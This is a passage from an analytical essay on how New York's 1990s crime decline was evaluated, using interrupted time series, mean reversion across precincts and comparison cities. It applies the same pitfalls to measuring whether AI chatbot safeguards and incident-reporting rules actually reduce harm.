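Regulators will therefore learn of some grave events through the new duties, but most of the public record will stay as it is. Nearly all the harmful responses about self-harm that Mengesha and colleagues tried to count would fall outside the Californian and New York definitions, as would the scams and false citations that fill much of the AIID. A new reporting duty also makes trends harder to study, because authorities will receive more reports once it starts even if the systems are no more dangerous.

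California's rules for self-driving cars are an example of a more useful reporting duty. Companies must report every collision, however minor, as well as their mileage, so anyone can calculate a collision rate. Abraham and colleagues know of no other area of AI that has both an incident count and a measure of use. Chatbot companies know how many conversations take place but publish that number only when they choose to.

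## When the decline began

Murder in New York was already falling when Giuliani and Bratton took office. Critics have argued since the 1990s that the two men's policies cannot have caused the part of the fall that came before them. Defenders reply that murder fell much faster afterward. Both sides are right about the numbers, so the dispute is about how much of the later fall would have happened anyway.

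### Murders before and after 1994

The murder counts below come from the NYPD's *Fewest Annual Murders and Shooting Incidents Ever Recorded in the Modern Era* (2018), a press release that gives the count for every year since 1939.

| Year | Murders | Change from previous year | Policies and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2,245 | +17.8% | Dinkins becomes mayor; Bratton takes over the Transit Police in April |
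| 1991 | 2,154 | −4.1% | |
| 1992 | 1,995 | −7.4% | Bratton leaves the subway |
| 1993 | 1,946 | −2.5% | |
| 1994 | 1,561 | −19.8% | Giuliani and Bratton take office in January; CompStat begins; Dinkins's extra officers are newly in service |
| 1995 | 1,177 | −24.6% | |
| 1996 | 983 | −16.5% | Bratton leaves the NYPD in April |
| 1997 | 770 | −21.7% | |
| 1998 | 633 | −17.8% | |

Between 1990 and 1998 the annual number of murders fell by 1,612. Of that decline, 18.5 percent (a drop of 299) came before 1994, too early for Giuliani, CompStat or Bratton's command of the NYPD to have contributed.

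The police expansion under Dinkins is harder to date. The law that funded it was passed before 1994, but according to the criminologist Bowling in *The Rise and Fall of New York Murder*, about 7,000 officers paid for by Dinkins's tax surcharge had just come into service when Bratton took over. Bratton later complained that Dinkins had spent two years' worth of the money on social programs instead of hiring officers at once.

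Zimring and Fagan (2000) point out in *Search for Causes in an Era of Crime Declines* that killings without a gun had been falling for eight years before any significant change in policing. Gun killings peaked around 1991, according to Bowling, so the decline that began in the early 1990s was mostly in gun killings.

The critics can also make too much of the early fall. In 1993 New York still had more murders than in any year before 1990. Murders had fallen by 24 percent between 1981 and 1985, then risen by 62 percent over the next five years, and at the end of 1993 nobody could have known that the new decline would last longer. The early fall looks like the start of a long decline only because murders kept falling after 1993.

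The decline also began at different times in different parts of the city. Bowling lists the yearly killings in some of the worst-hit precincts. In the 34th, in upper Manhattan, they fell steadily from 119 in 1991 to 75 in 1993 and 18 in 1995, and the decline began well before Giuliani took office. In Brooklyn's 75th, they rose from 107 in 1991 to 125 in 1993, then fell to 44 in 1995. The timing of a policy that began in 1994 fits the decline in the 75th much better than the decline in the 34th.

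### Adjusting for the trend

In his conversation with Karmen, Moskos accepts that crack violence began to decline around 1990. But he argues that the steepest drop in murders began in 1994 and was too sharp and fast for cultural change alone to explain. He is right about when the steepest drop began. The largest annual fall in murders before 1994 was 7.4 percent, and the smallest from 1994 to 1998 was 16.5 percent. Testing whether cultural change alone could explain the drop requires an estimate of how murders would have changed without the new policing.

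An interrupted time series makes that estimate from the past. The analyst fits a line to the period before the policy, extends it, and looks for a change in level or slope when the policy starts:

rate at time t = a + b × t + c × D + d × D × (t − T) + error

Here T is the time at which the policy starts, and D is 0 before T and 1 from then on. The other letters are numbers to estimate:

- a is the level at the beginning of the series;
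- b is the prior slope, or how much the rate was already changing per period;
- c is the change in level when the policy starts;
- d is the change in slope afterward.

Suppose a rate runs 100, 90, 80 before a policy and 70, 60, 50 after it. The rate was already falling by 10 per period, and continuing that trend gives exactly 70, 60 and 50, so c, d and the estimated effect are all zero. A simple before-and-after comparison would put the policy's effect at a reduction of 30, because the average fell from 90 to 60. If the later values had been 60, 50, 40, c would be −10, an immediate drop on top of the old trend. If they had been 70, 55, 40, there would be no immediate drop, but d would be −5 because the rate would be falling by 15 per period instead of 10.

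Moskos is right that there was a break in New York's murders, unlike in the first of these examples. A line fitted to the murder counts for 1990 through 1993 falls by about 106 a year and reaches 1,399 in 1998, when the actual count was 633. Fitting the whole equation with 1994 as the starting point gives a c of about −344 and a d of about −121, so murders dropped below the old trend at once and then fell more than twice as fast as before.

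The old trend still accounts for about 45 percent of the drop in murders that a before-and-after comparison would credit to the new policing. Murders averaged 2,085 a year before 1994 and 1,025 in the five years from 1994, a difference of 1,060. The later average was 585 a year fewer than if the old trend had continued.

The same arithmetic applies to Bratton's 1996 statement that "we saved over 2,500 lives". By the end of that year, murders since January 1994 were about 1,400 below the extended trend line and about 2,100 below what they would have been at the 1993 level. To reach 2,500, murders without him would have had to go back up to an average of nearly 2,075 a year. That could have happened, given the rise after 1985, but it is a stronger assumption than that the trend would have continued.

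The size of the shortfall depends on the line, which is drawn from only four points. If the line starts in 1986 instead of 1990, it includes the years when crack was driving murders up, and it slopes upward by 63 murders a year. The shortfall in 1998 is then 1,825 murders instead of 766. Neither line is a very believable forecast, because the one from 1990 starts at the worst year on record and the one from 1986 extends the surge of the late 1980s for another decade.

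A straight line may also be the wrong model for the decline. Bowling observes that one killing often leads to another in revenge. Killings might then behave like an epidemic, which can shrink slowly at first and collapse once it passes a tipping point. In that case the steepest fall could come years after the cause, and the acceleration in 1994 would need no new explanation. Kelling and Bratton instead use a tipping point to explain how police action could reduce subway crime so suddenly. If either version is right, the date of the steepest fall is weaker evidence than Moskos takes it to be.

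Even a sharp break in 1994 would have several possible causes. Giuliani, Bratton, CompStat and most of Dinkins's officers arrived within months of one another, and Bratton published his seven crime strategies during his first year. Annual figures cannot separate their effects. A break would make it more likely that something about the police mattered, but it would not establish that broken windows policing or any one official deserved the credit.

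### Subway crime under Bratton

Moskos also argues that crime fell first in the subway, where Bratton was in charge from April 1990, while crime on the streets was still high. *Fix the Subway, Not Society* (Moskos 2025) reports that in 1991 the transit police doubled misdemeanor arrests to 2,000 a month and raised the number of people they ejected for breaking the rules from about 1,500 to 8,500 a month. Subway crime fell by 15 percent that year, compared with 4.4 percent citywide.

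This is better evidence than the citywide break in one respect. Kelling and Bratton report that robberies of passengers had been increasing in the late 1980s, so the fall in subway crime was not the continuation of an earlier trend. Riders were victims of 17,497 felonies in 1990, according to the Manhattan Institute (2016), a think tank, and 15 percent of that is about 2,600. Chance could not produce a change of that size, though it could easily explain the fall in subway murders from 26 to 20, which Moskos also cites.

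But crime in the city, including murder, also fell in 1991. The two declines begin together in annual figures, so subway crime did not clearly fall first. It did fall more than three times as fast, which supports the narrower claim that crime fell faster where Bratton was in charge.

The starting date also marks more than one change. In January 1990 a court ruled against the Transit Authority in a lawsuit by advocates for homeless people, and the authority took down its posted rules of conduct. An appeals court reversed the decision in May, one month after Bratton arrived. That winter the authority ran six buses that took 1,253 people from the subway to city shelters. The new police chief, the legal right to enforce the rules and the bus program all began within a year of one another, in addition to the other subway improvements that Kelling and Bratton acknowledge.

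An earlier experiment on the same subway shows how an evaluation can end too soon. In April 1965 the city put a police officer on every train between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. Moskos writes that major subway crime fell by 65 percent over the following year, although some of it moved to buses. Subway crime began to rise again in 1967. In the equation above, the drop would appear as a large negative c and the later rise as a positive d. An evaluation that stopped after a year would have found only the drop.

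### Arrests and baseball titles

A different approach is to measure how heavily a policy was applied each year or month, and test whether crime fell when it was applied more heavily. For broken windows policing, researchers have mostly used the number of misdemeanor arrests as the measure.

The economists Hope Corman and Naci Mocan analyzed monthly figures for the whole city from 1970 to 2000. According to *Broken Windows*, Harcourt and Ludwig's 2006 reanalysis of the New York evidence, Corman and Mocan controlled for unemployment, the minimum wage, imprisonment, the size of the police force, the number of 14- to 16-year-olds and crime in earlier months. They estimated that a 10 percent increase in misdemeanor arrests reduced robberies by 2.5 to 3.2 percent and car thefts by 1.6 to 2.1 percent. Only 9.4 percent of the arrests they examined led to a jail sentence, for an average of 27.5 days,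 so they thought the arrests were more likely to have reduced crime by deterring people than by keeping offenders in jail.

Misdemeanor arrests nearly doubled between 1994 and 2000. If the percentages compound, a doubling would reduce robberies by roughly 16 to 20 percent and car thefts by roughly 10 to 14 percent. Those reductions would be worthwhile, but they are small compared with the declines New York saw. Corman and Mocan also found no strong evidence of an effect on other crimes. The best citywide study in favor of misdemeanor arrests therefore does not explain the break in murders, on which Moskos's argument rests.

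Greenberg (2013), in *Studying New York City's Crime Decline*, used annual figures to follow the city's precincts from 1988 to 2001. He found no evidence that misdemeanor arrests had reduced homicide, robbery or aggravated assault. Felony arrests had reduced robberies, but only modestly, and most of the decline in all three crimes had other causes. This contradicts Corman and Mocan on robbery, though both results could be right if arrests in one precinct deterred robbers all over the city, because a comparison of precincts would miss much of that effect. Greenberg's finding concerns arrests, so it does not show whether CompStat worked in some other way, such as by sending officers to the right streets.

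Harcourt and Ludwig use a parody to object to the citywide approach itself. Under their "Broken Yankees Hypothesis", New Yorkers bond in bars and restaurants when the Yankees baseball team does well, and so they commit fewer murders. Harcourt and Ludwig used the running total of World Series titles the team had won since 1921 to predict the homicide rate. When they controlled for murders in earlier years, more titles often went with fewer murders to a statistically significant degree, although the size of the estimate depended on how many earlier years they included.

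The comparison misleads because it uses a running total, which can only go up. The total rose quickly in the late 1990s, while murders were falling. Misdemeanor arrests, the stock market and the number of people with e-mail also rose quickly then. In a single city, each of these has essentially one big rise to compare with one big fall in murders, whether the data are divided into 31 years or 372 months. Monthly figures can date a change more precisely, but they can't show what would have happened to murders if the Yankees had won and the police had done nothing new.

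Harcourt and Ludwig's baseball parody doesn't refute Corman and Mocan. Corman and Mocan would not share their monthly series, so Harcourt and Ludwig had to use annual data, and a correlation between two trends is easier to find in annual data without the other controls. We also have much better reason to believe that arrests deter robbers than that baseball does. But this means that a good part of the case that arrests reduced robbery rests on that prior belief rather than on the time series.

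The Yankees' championships cannot explain most of the fall in New York's murders between 1990 and 1998, because two-thirds of it had happened by the end of 1995 and the team won the first title of that run in October 1996. Although timing rules out causes that came too late, it gives no basis for choosing among the many that came at the right time in New York, including whatever was reducing crime in other cities in the same years.

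### Dating an AI safety policy

Recorded AI incidents relative to use fell by about 80 percent from 2023 to 2025, but this trend consists of only three annual points. An interrupted time series equation has four unknowns, which three points cannot determine. If a policy began in January 2025, the two earlier points would give a prior slope but no measure of its reliability, and the single later point could not show whether the level had dropped or the slope had steepened. If the policy began in January 2024, there would be only one earlier point and therefore no prior slope. New York's result depended on the choice of starting year even with nine annual figures, and nine years of AI data would reach back to well before ChatGPT.

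An evaluation also needs a clear starting date, and a law's effects rarely have one. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, but companies can change their practices earlier. Any improvement they make in 2026 will count as part of the trend before the law, so the estimated effect will be too small. Other companies may wait until regulators first enforce it. Dinkins's police law had the same problem because the money, hiring and patrols were spread over several years.

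A gradual rollout can even make an effective policy look harmful. Suppose a filter cuts a harm from 100 to 80 per million conversations, and a developer extends it to another quarter of its users each month. The rate falls from 100 to 95, 90, 85 and then 80, where it stays. If the developer announces the filter only when it reaches everybody, an analyst may treat that month as the start. Projecting the trend from the previous three months (95, 90 and 85) gives 80, 75 and 70 for that month and the next two. The actual rate is 80 in all three, so the filter appears to have increased the harm. The analyst can avoid this error by replacing D with the share of conversations the filter covered each month (0, 0.25, 0.5 and so on), but outsiders can do this only if the developer publishes that share.

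The 2025 example with the clearest dates is OpenAI's work on conversations about suicide and self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the share of undesirable responses fell with the release of GPT-5 in August and again with the October update. On a graph, this looks like a textbook interrupted time series with two drops, but they assumed the flat line before August. OpenAI graded model versions, and nobody measured the harm month by month.

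That is partly an advantage for the question of timing, since such grades do not depend on use or press coverage. But the trend from version to version could mislead. If several earlier models had each cut the share of bad responses by half or more, then GPT-5 and the October update would be continuing an existing trend, and OpenAI's latest safeguards would deserve less of the credit. Scores for four or five older models on the same test would settle this, and producing them would take little work for any model that still runs.

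Annual data are too infrequent to show when harm in actual use began to fall, and quarterly data are not much better. The two OpenAI changes were about two months apart, so monthly data give two readings between them and weekly data give about eight. Statisticians commonly advise at least 100 observations for ARIMA models, a standard way to separate trends from random movement in a series. Collecting that many takes more than eight years with monthly data but less than two with weekly data. It also helps to have a full year of data from before the policy, because use may rise and fall with the school calendar.

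More frequent readings help only if there are enough events to count. Suppose a database records two incidents a month and a safeguard halves the true number. The database would record about 24 incidents in the year before the safeguard and 12 in the year after, a difference only twice its standard error even with no trend to adjust for. With 20 incidents a month, three months on each side would give about 60 and 30, a difference more than three times its standard error. News databases rarely collect that many comparable incidents of one kind, but a large chatbot company could count thousands of harmful responses by grading a random sample of conversations every week. The company would also have to date each event by when it happened, because long reporting delays, like those for self-driving cars, would make the break appear months after the policy.

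## Why the worst-hit places improve most

Citywide data give researchers only one rise in arrests to compare with one fall in crime, so Kelling and Sousa (2001), in *Do Police Matter?*, compared the city's police precincts. They found that violent crime had fallen most where the police made the most misdemeanor arrests. But the police made most of those arrests in the most violent precincts, and unusually bad numbers tend to improve whether or not anyone acts. This tendency, called mean reversion, can make a useless policy look effective if officials aim it at the worst-hit places.

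### How mean reversion works

A place's crime rate in any one year reflects both its usual conditions and temporary ones, such as bad luck or a passing problem. The place with the highest rate this year probably has a high usual rate, but it has probably also had a bad year. Next year the temporary conditions are as likely to be good as bad, so the rate will tend to fall toward its usual level.

If the average and the spread of the rates stay the same, the size of the expected fall depends on r, the correlation between the places' rates in one year and the next:

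expected rate next year = average + r × (this year's rate − average)

Suppose the average is 20, the worst place has a rate of 40, and r is 0.6. The expected rate for that place next year is 20 + 0.6 × 20 = 32, a fall of 20 percent without any policy. The expected rate would stay at 40 if r were 1 and fall to 20 if r were 0.

CompStat was prone to this illusion because it directed attention to crimes that had just increased. Kelling and Sousa report that in Brooklyn's 67th precinct, grand larcenies during February and March rose from 58 in 1999 to 109 in 2000. Officers found that most were thefts of airbags from particular models of car. They put out a decoy car, fitted airbags with tracking devices and made many arrests, and the thefts fell back to about the previous year's level. The police may well have stopped the thieves, but Kelling and Sousa concede that a spike followed by a fall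 has several possible explanations. They were less careful in their City Journal summary, where they credited CompStat because a type of crime usually declined once commanders had focused on it. If commanders focus on crimes that have just spiked, those crimes will usually decline even without their attention.

### Seventy-five precincts as separate cities

Kelling and Sousa's design had several strengths. They treated each of 75 precincts, with nearly 100,000 residents on average, as a small city and followed it from 1989 to 1998. This gave them 750 annual observations instead of the ten they would have had from citywide data. Murder is too rare to study in a single precinct, so they used the total of murders, rapes, robberies and felony assaults. To account for the main rival explanations, they included the number of young men enrolled in each precinct's public high schools and, for each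 of the five boroughs, unemployment and cocaine-related hospital discharges.

Kelling and Sousa's best argument was that misdemeanor arrests rose and violent crime fell at about the same time in very different precincts. Income per head was $40,715 in Greenwich Village and $11,815 in Flatbush, where violence and crack had done far more damage, yet this happened in both. They saw a similar pattern in most of the city and thought it unlikely to be a coincidence in so many places.

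Kelling and Sousa then fitted a growth model, in which each precinct has its own starting level and yearly trend, to test which factors went with a steeper decline. Violent crime in the average precinct fell by about 131 offenses a year. It fell faster in precincts with more misdemeanor arrests, with a coefficient of −0.036 and a standard error of 0.003. The numbers of young men and cocaine cases had no significant relationship with the trend, and higher unemployment went with less crime, which they admitted they could not explain with certainty. From the coefficient for arrests, they estimated that about every 28 additional misdemeanor arrests prevented one violent crime. Over the decade this came to more than 60,000 violent crimes, or 5 percent of the total. They suspected that this was a minimum, because the police had emphasized broken windows policing for only half of the period.

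The estimate of 60,000 prevented violent crimes may be too high even if the ratio is right. Precincts averaged 1,811 misdemeanor arrests in 1989, 1,779 in 1993 and 3,034 in 1998. If arrests changed steadily between those years, the city made about 1.6 million in total, and preventing one violent crime for every 28 arrests would give about 58,000. The estimate therefore seems to count every misdemeanor arrest of the decade as broken windows policing, including those made before Giuliani took office. Only about 280,000 of the arrests were above the 1993 level, and at the same ratio they would have prevented about 10,000 violent crimes.

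The argument from coincidence is also weaker than it looks. Kelling and Sousa themselves say that the precincts received the new policing at the same time. The precincts also shared most of the city's other changes in those years, so a single citywide cause could have produced 75 similar declines. The few precincts where enforcement did not increase are more informative. Misdemeanor arrests fell in the 10th precinct and barely changed in the 13th, 14th and 18th, but violent crime fell in every precinct in the city. Kelling and Sousa explain the 14th, in midtown Manhattan, by noting that business groups and transport authorities had begun restoring order there before 1994. That is plausible, but it means that arrest counts are a poor measure of how much order anyone restored.

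### The reanalysis by Harcourt and Ludwig

Kelling and Sousa did not share their data, so Harcourt and Ludwig assembled the same precinct figures themselves. They reduced the growth model to a single equation:

VC(i, t) = β1 + β2 × MA(i) + β3 × t + β4 × MA(i) × t + error

Here VC(i, t) is the number of violent crimes in precinct i in year t, and MA(i) is the precinct's average number of misdemeanor arrests per year over the whole decade. The coefficients have the following meanings:

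- β1 is a constant;
- β2 shows whether precincts with more arrests had more crime to begin with;
- β3 is the trend that all precincts share;
- β4 shows whether crime fell faster in precincts with more arrests.

Harcourt and Ludwig exactly reproduced the original estimate of β4, −0.036 with a standard error of 0.003, but the two sides disagree about how to interpret it.

MA(i) does not vary with t, so the equation omits the increase in arrests after 1993, which was the policy itself. A precinct with a steady 2,000 arrests a year counts the same as one that went from 1,000 to 3,000. In effect, the equation relates the level of arrests to the change in crime. Harcourt and Ludwig use two imaginary precincts to show how badly this can mislead.

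| | Arrests in 1989, 1990, 1991 | Average arrests | Violent crimes in 1989, 1990, 1991 | Yearly change in crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precinct 1 | 150, 100, 50 | 100 | 500, 400, 300 | −100 |
| Precinct 2 | 75, 50, 25 | 50 | 500, 475, 450 | −25 |

Precinct 1 has more arrests on average and a faster fall in crime, so the equation would associate more arrests with falling crime. But the police were making fewer arrests every year in both precincts, and crime fell faster where they cut arrests more, so comparing the changes would lead to the opposite conclusion.

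In the real data, the precincts that were most violent in 1989 had the most misdemeanor arrests that year, the largest increases in arrests by 1998, and the largest falls in violent crime. Violence had also tended to rise most in these precincts between 1984 and 1989, during the crack epidemic. Harcourt and Ludwig call this pattern "Newton's Law of Crime", meaning that what goes up must come down.

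This idea is broader than textbook mean reversion. The National Academies' *Proactive Policing* (2018) describes the textbook version, in which police respond to a random increase in crime that would have subsided by itself. Randomness cannot explain much here, because the 67th precinct recorded 3,741 violent crimes in 1993, and chance alone would move a count of that size by only about 2 percent from one year to the next. Harcourt and Ludwig's argument therefore depends on a real surge in violence that was bound to pass.

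To test it, they took the change in each precinct's violent crime between 1989 and 1998 and related it to average arrests, adding more controls at each step. Without controls, the coefficient on arrests was −0.303. This is roughly nine times Kelling and Sousa's −0.036, because it covers nine yearly steps instead of one. (It also exposes a slip in the ratio of one crime to 28 arrests. If a precinct averaged 28 more arrests a year, the model implies one fewer violent crime after one year but nine fewer after nine.)

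| Controls | Coefficient on arrests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.303 | 0.035 |
| Rise in violence, 1984–1989 | −0.221 | 0.023 |
| Violence in 1989 | −0.079 | 0.019 |
| Both of the above | −0.082 | 0.022 |
| Both, plus the change in police numbers | −0.101 | 0.019 |
| All of these, plus social and demographic changes | −0.031 | 0.024 |

About three-quarters of the apparent effect disappears once the equation includes how violent each precinct was in 1989. The last step adds changes in poverty, age, racial composition, households headed by women, public assistance and vacant housing. The coefficient then shrinks to a tenth of its original size and is no longer statistically significant.

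These results undermine Kelling and Sousa's estimate, but they support mean reversion less clearly than Harcourt and Ludwig suggest. They write that controlling for the rise in violence from 1984 to 1989 also removes more than two-thirds of the effect, but in their table that control on its own removes only about a quarter. This matters because the earlier rise is the most direct measure of a temporary surge. If two precincts were equally violent in 1989, mean reversion predicts that one that had recently deteriorated will improve more than one that had been violent for years. But when the equation includes violence in 1989, the estimated effect of the earlier rise is close to zero, though imprecise (−0.069, standard error 0.162).

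A simpler process could produce the same table without any surge. If violent crime halves everywhere, a precinct with 4,000 violent crimes will have 2,000 fewer and one with 1,000 will have 500 fewer. The worse precinct improves more in absolute numbers but not in percentage terms. The coefficient on violence in 1989 was −0.546, about what a uniform fall of 55 percent would give, and violent crime in the city did fall by over 50 percent between 1990 and 1998. Comparing percentage changes would help separate the two explanations.

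Harcourt and Ludwig's objection holds under either explanation, because the precincts with the most arrests would have had the largest falls even if the arrests achieved nothing. But if a surge passed by itself, any policy could have caused less of the fall, whereas a uniform fall could have come from a citywide change in policing such as CompStat.

Harcourt and Ludwig also compared changes in arrests with changes in crime, which is closer to the question of interest. They write that more arrests went with more crime, if anything, but the coefficients in their table are negative, which would mean the opposite. With all the controls, the coefficient is 0.004 in size with a standard error of 0.030, so it is practically zero whichever sign is correct.

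### What "not proven" means

Harcourt and Ludwig concluded that the effect of the arrests on crime in New York was "not proven", which is different from finding that the arrests had no effect. The 95 percent range around their final estimate runs from about −0.078 to +0.016, so the data are compatible with a slight increase in crime, no effect, or a reduction about a quarter as large as the one estimated without controls.

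Some of those controls may also hide a real benefit. If safer streets filled vacant apartments, controlling for vacant housing attributes part of the police's effect on crime to housing. On the other hand, *Proactive Policing* points out that studies of this kind omit the other tactics police were using in the same precincts, because nobody had the data. If officers who made more misdemeanor arrests were also closing more drug markets, these studies would attribute the effects of both to the arrests.

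Kelling and Sousa each responded to Harcourt, but neither response dealt with mean reversion. In *There Are No Cracks in the Broken Windows*, Kelling and Bratton accuse Harcourt of dropping two inconvenient neighborhoods from a different reanalysis, which used the political scientist Wesley Skogan's data on disorder and robbery. That complaint does not affect the precinct figures.

Sousa gives a more relevant reply in City Journal. He says that he and Kelling used misdemeanor arrests only as a proxy, because few other measures were available over so many years. In the precincts they visited, officers usually dealt with minor offenses informally rather than by arrest. This is a fair defense of broken windows policing, since warnings and persuasion could work even if arrests do not. But if arrests are a bad measure of the policy, the 2001 estimate of −0.036 does not measure the policy's effect.

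Sousa also cites independent support from Messner, Galea and colleagues (2007). In *Policing, Drugs, and the Homicide Decline in New York City*, they studied 74 precincts from 1990 to 1999 and found that increases in misdemeanor arrest rates went with decreases in homicide. They compared changes in arrest rates with changes in homicide, so Harcourt and Ludwig's objection about levels does not apply. They also controlled for felony arrests and had a better measure of drug use than Kelling and Sousa, the share of people killed in accidents who had cocaine in their bodies. According to Sousa, they found the conflict with Harcourt and Ludwig's results "perplexing".

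Messner and colleagues' result is the best precinct evidence for the police side, though it is narrower than Kelling and Sousa's claim. The effect appeared for gun homicides but not for other homicides. Falling cocaine use was also associated with falling homicide, whereas Kelling and Sousa, using a cruder measure, had found no such link for violent crime. The result could still include some mean reversion if the police increased arrests most where killings had surged and the cocaine measure missed part of the reason for the surge. Greenberg's precinct study, however, found no effect on homicide.

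Finally, Sousa cites a review by the criminologist Anthony Braga and his coauthors, which combined the most rigorous studies from many cities and found that policing disorder reduces crime. That result depends on how police do it. The 2024 update, *Disorder policing to reduce crime* (Braga, Schnell and Welsh, 2024), covered 56 studies and found no significant reduction in crime from aggressive order maintenance. The National Academies committee likewise concluded that making more misdemeanor arrests alone has small to null effects. It found better evidence for programs that also try to fix the conditions behind disorder in particular places.

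### Safeguards that follow a scandal

AI companies and regulators often act after something has gone wrong, and they act first on the product in the headlines. That product has usually just had more incidents than normal, so its incident rate is likely to fall whatever they do.

In the invented example below, five chatbots each have 10 million conversations a year and the same underlying rate of two incidents per million. Each should therefore have about 20 incidents a year, but chance typically moves the count up or down by four or five. After the first year, the developer of chatbot C adds a safeguard that does nothing.

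| Chatbot | Incidents in year 1 | Incidents in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 20 |
| B | 21 | 17 |
| C (safeguard added after year 1) | 27 | 21 |
| D | 19 | 24 |
| E | 15 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

C's incidents fall by 22 percent. If the developer compares C with the other four chatbots to be more rigorous, the error grows. Choosing the unluckiest chatbot for the safeguard leaves a luckier group for comparison, and that group's average rises from 18.25 to 19.75. C's incidents have fallen by 6 while the others' average has risen by 1.5, so the useless safeguard seems to have prevented 7.5 incidents.

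Larger samples reduce this kind of error. If each chatbot had 20,000 recorded incidents instead of 20, chance would move the count by less than 1 percent. But a large sample doesn't protect against real, temporary surges. A trick for getting around a chatbot's rules can spread on social media for a few weeks and then fall out of use. A safeguard introduced at the peak will appear to have ended the surge, much as a rise in arrests at the peak of the crack epidemic would seem to have ended the violence.

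ChatGPT's safeguards on suicide and self-harm are a real example of a response to a spike, at least in public attention. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. The company introduced parental controls in September, followed by the October update. Mengesha and colleagues matched 12 AI Incident Database entries for 2025. If there are six for 2026, the count will have halved after the safeguards. But such a small count would probably fall after a record year even without them, especially if reporters had moved on to other subjects.

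OpenAI's own grades are much less exposed to this problem, but the choice of conversations can still cause mean reversion in such a test. Suppose a chatbot has a random one-in-five chance of giving a bad answer each time it is asked a question. Testers give it 1,000 prompts and build their test from the 200 it gets wrong. If they give it those 200 prompts again, it will answer about 40 badly. Its failure rate will have dropped from 100 to about 20 percent although the chatbot has not changed.

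Running the old model again on the finished test removes the part of the improvement due to luck. The test would still favor the new model, because it would consist of the old model's weak points and leave out any that only the new model has. Testers can avoid this by choosing the prompts before they see either model's answers.

### Separating a safeguard's effect from mean reversion

The simplest remedy is more data from before the policy. If chatbot C had 19, 22 and 20 incidents in the three years before the year it had 27, then 27 was probably unusually high and the fall to 21 was a return to normal. If it had 26, 28 and 27 in those years, the fall to 21 is more likely to be a real improvement. Kelling and Sousa's series began in 1989, when violence was already near its peak, so Harcourt and Ludwig had to go back to 1984 to see which precincts had recently deteriorated.

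An analyst can also run a placebo test on earlier data by picking the worst product in each year when nobody introduced a safeguard and measuring how much it improved the next year. With five chatbots like those in the example, the worst will average about 25 incidents and then return to about 20. That is a fall of about 20 percent without any safeguard, so C's fall of 22 percent looks unremarkable.

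A developer without a long record can use one set of data to choose a target and another as the baseline. It might pick its worst product using figures from January to June, measure again from July to September, and only then turn the safeguard on. The second measurement will exclude most of the bad luck that made the product look worst, although a slower surge may still affect it. Waiting leaves users unprotected for three more months, so for a serious harm it would be better to act at once and accept a weaker evaluation.

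Another remedy is to compare the product with others that had equally high incident counts. If C and another chatbot both had 27 incidents and only C received a safeguard, mean reversion should lower both counts, and the difference between them afterward is a fairer estimate of the safeguard's effect. But matching on a single year can mislead if the products' usual counts differ. Suppose C usually has 25 incidents and the other chatbot usually has 15. When both return to their usual counts, the safeguard seems to have added ten incidents. The two products need similar counts over several years, as well as in the peak year.

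Mean reversion causes trouble because a bad result determines who gets the policy, so it also helps to choose the targets beforehand. A developer could announce in January the order in which its products will receive a new filter, and keep to that order whatever happens in the spring. A regulator could set a threshold in advance, such as a mandatory review for any product with more than 25 incidents. It could later compare products just above the threshold with those just below it, since a chatbot with 26 incidents has probably had about as much bad luck as one with 24.

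Defenders of broken windows policing have proposed a stricter version of the same idea. *A Quarter Century of Broken Windows* (The American Interest, 2006) says a proper test would randomly assign precincts to order maintenance or conventional policing, and check whether crime had merely moved to nearby areas. It adds that such tests have been rare. New York introduced its new policing everywhere at once, so researchers had to look to other cities for places without it.

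## What comparison cities show, and what could play their part for AI

Crime also fell in most other large US cities during the 1990s. The standard way to use them as a comparison is to subtract their change from New York's, which economists call difference-in-differences:

estimated effect = change where the policy applied − change where it did not

Suppose robberies fall from 100 to 60 per 10,000 residents in a city with a new policy, and from 100 to 75 in a city without it. The policy's estimated effect is the difference between the two declines, 40 minus 25, or 15 fewer robberies per 10,000 residents. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that lowered robbery equally in both cities, even if nobody knows what it was. An interrupted time series has no comparison city, so it can't remove these shared effects in the same way.

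The method assumes that crime rates in the two cities would have moved in parallel without the policy. Nobody can check this for the years after the policy began, but it is easier to believe if the rates moved together beforehand. The rates can start at different levels, but then it matters whether "in parallel" means by equal amounts or by equal percentages. If the city with the policy starts at 30 murders per 100,000 residents and the other at 10, a common cause that cuts murder by 40 percent in both lowers the rates by 12 and 4. Subtracting one fall from the other then wrongly credits the policy with preventing eight murders per 100,000. Analysts often avoid this error by comparing the logarithms of the rates, which change by equal amounts when the rates change by equal percentages.

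The policy in one city must also not affect crime in the others. The statistician Berk (2005), in *Knowing When to Fold ’Em*, discusses this "no interference" assumption and thinks that the distance between cities may be a sufficient buffer. That is reasonable for criminals, who seldom travel as far as from New York to Houston to commit crimes, but distance doesn't prevent police chiefs from copying another city's policy.

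### Zimring's estimate of the police effect

Zimring compares New York's crime decline with the median decline in the other nine of the ten largest US cities. For New York, he uses the median decline in the major boroughs excluding Manhattan, because changes in Manhattan's population might have lowered crime there anyway. He calls the difference between the two medians the effect of policing.

| Offense | New York's extra decline, as a share of the 1990 level |
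|---|---|
| Robbery, burglary, car theft | 21 to 32 points |
| Homicide, rape | about half as much |
| Assault | 4 points |
| Larceny | 2 points |

The pattern makes sense if the police mainly affected what happened in the street. The small advantage for larceny also supports Bratton's argument that the figures were not doctored. The hospital records cast so much doubt on the assault figures that the true advantage there could easily be zero rather than four points.

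Attributing the whole difference to policing assumes that nothing else set New York apart. Zimring defends this assumption by ruling out other explanations. The share of residents aged 15 to 29 fell at the national rate, economic growth did not push poverty or unemployment below the national average, and the city locked up fewer people while the rest of the country locked up more. These are good reasons, but the difference would still include the effects of any local causes that nobody measured. Zimring himself remarks that police effects of this size would be unprecedented.

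He also split the two decades by whether the police force was growing or shrinking. New York's average advantage over the other cities was 21 points while the force grew by 50 percent, and 21 points again while it later shrank by 19 percent. If extra officers had been the main cause, the advantage should have narrowed. Zimring still thinks the extra officers probably mattered, since the force remained larger than in 1990 and its effects may have accumulated. He adds that the number of officers per serious crime kept falling because crime fell faster than the force. That must be a slip, because the ratio would then have risen, which would help his argument.

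Comparing cities cannot separate the effects of tactics that one city adopted together. Zimring's grades for eight such tactics therefore depend heavily on evidence from elsewhere.

| Tactic | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hot spots | Effective | Scientific evaluations in other cities |
| Closing public drug markets | Effective | Indicators specific to drugs improved |
| More officers | Probably effective | Size and persistence of the city's decline |
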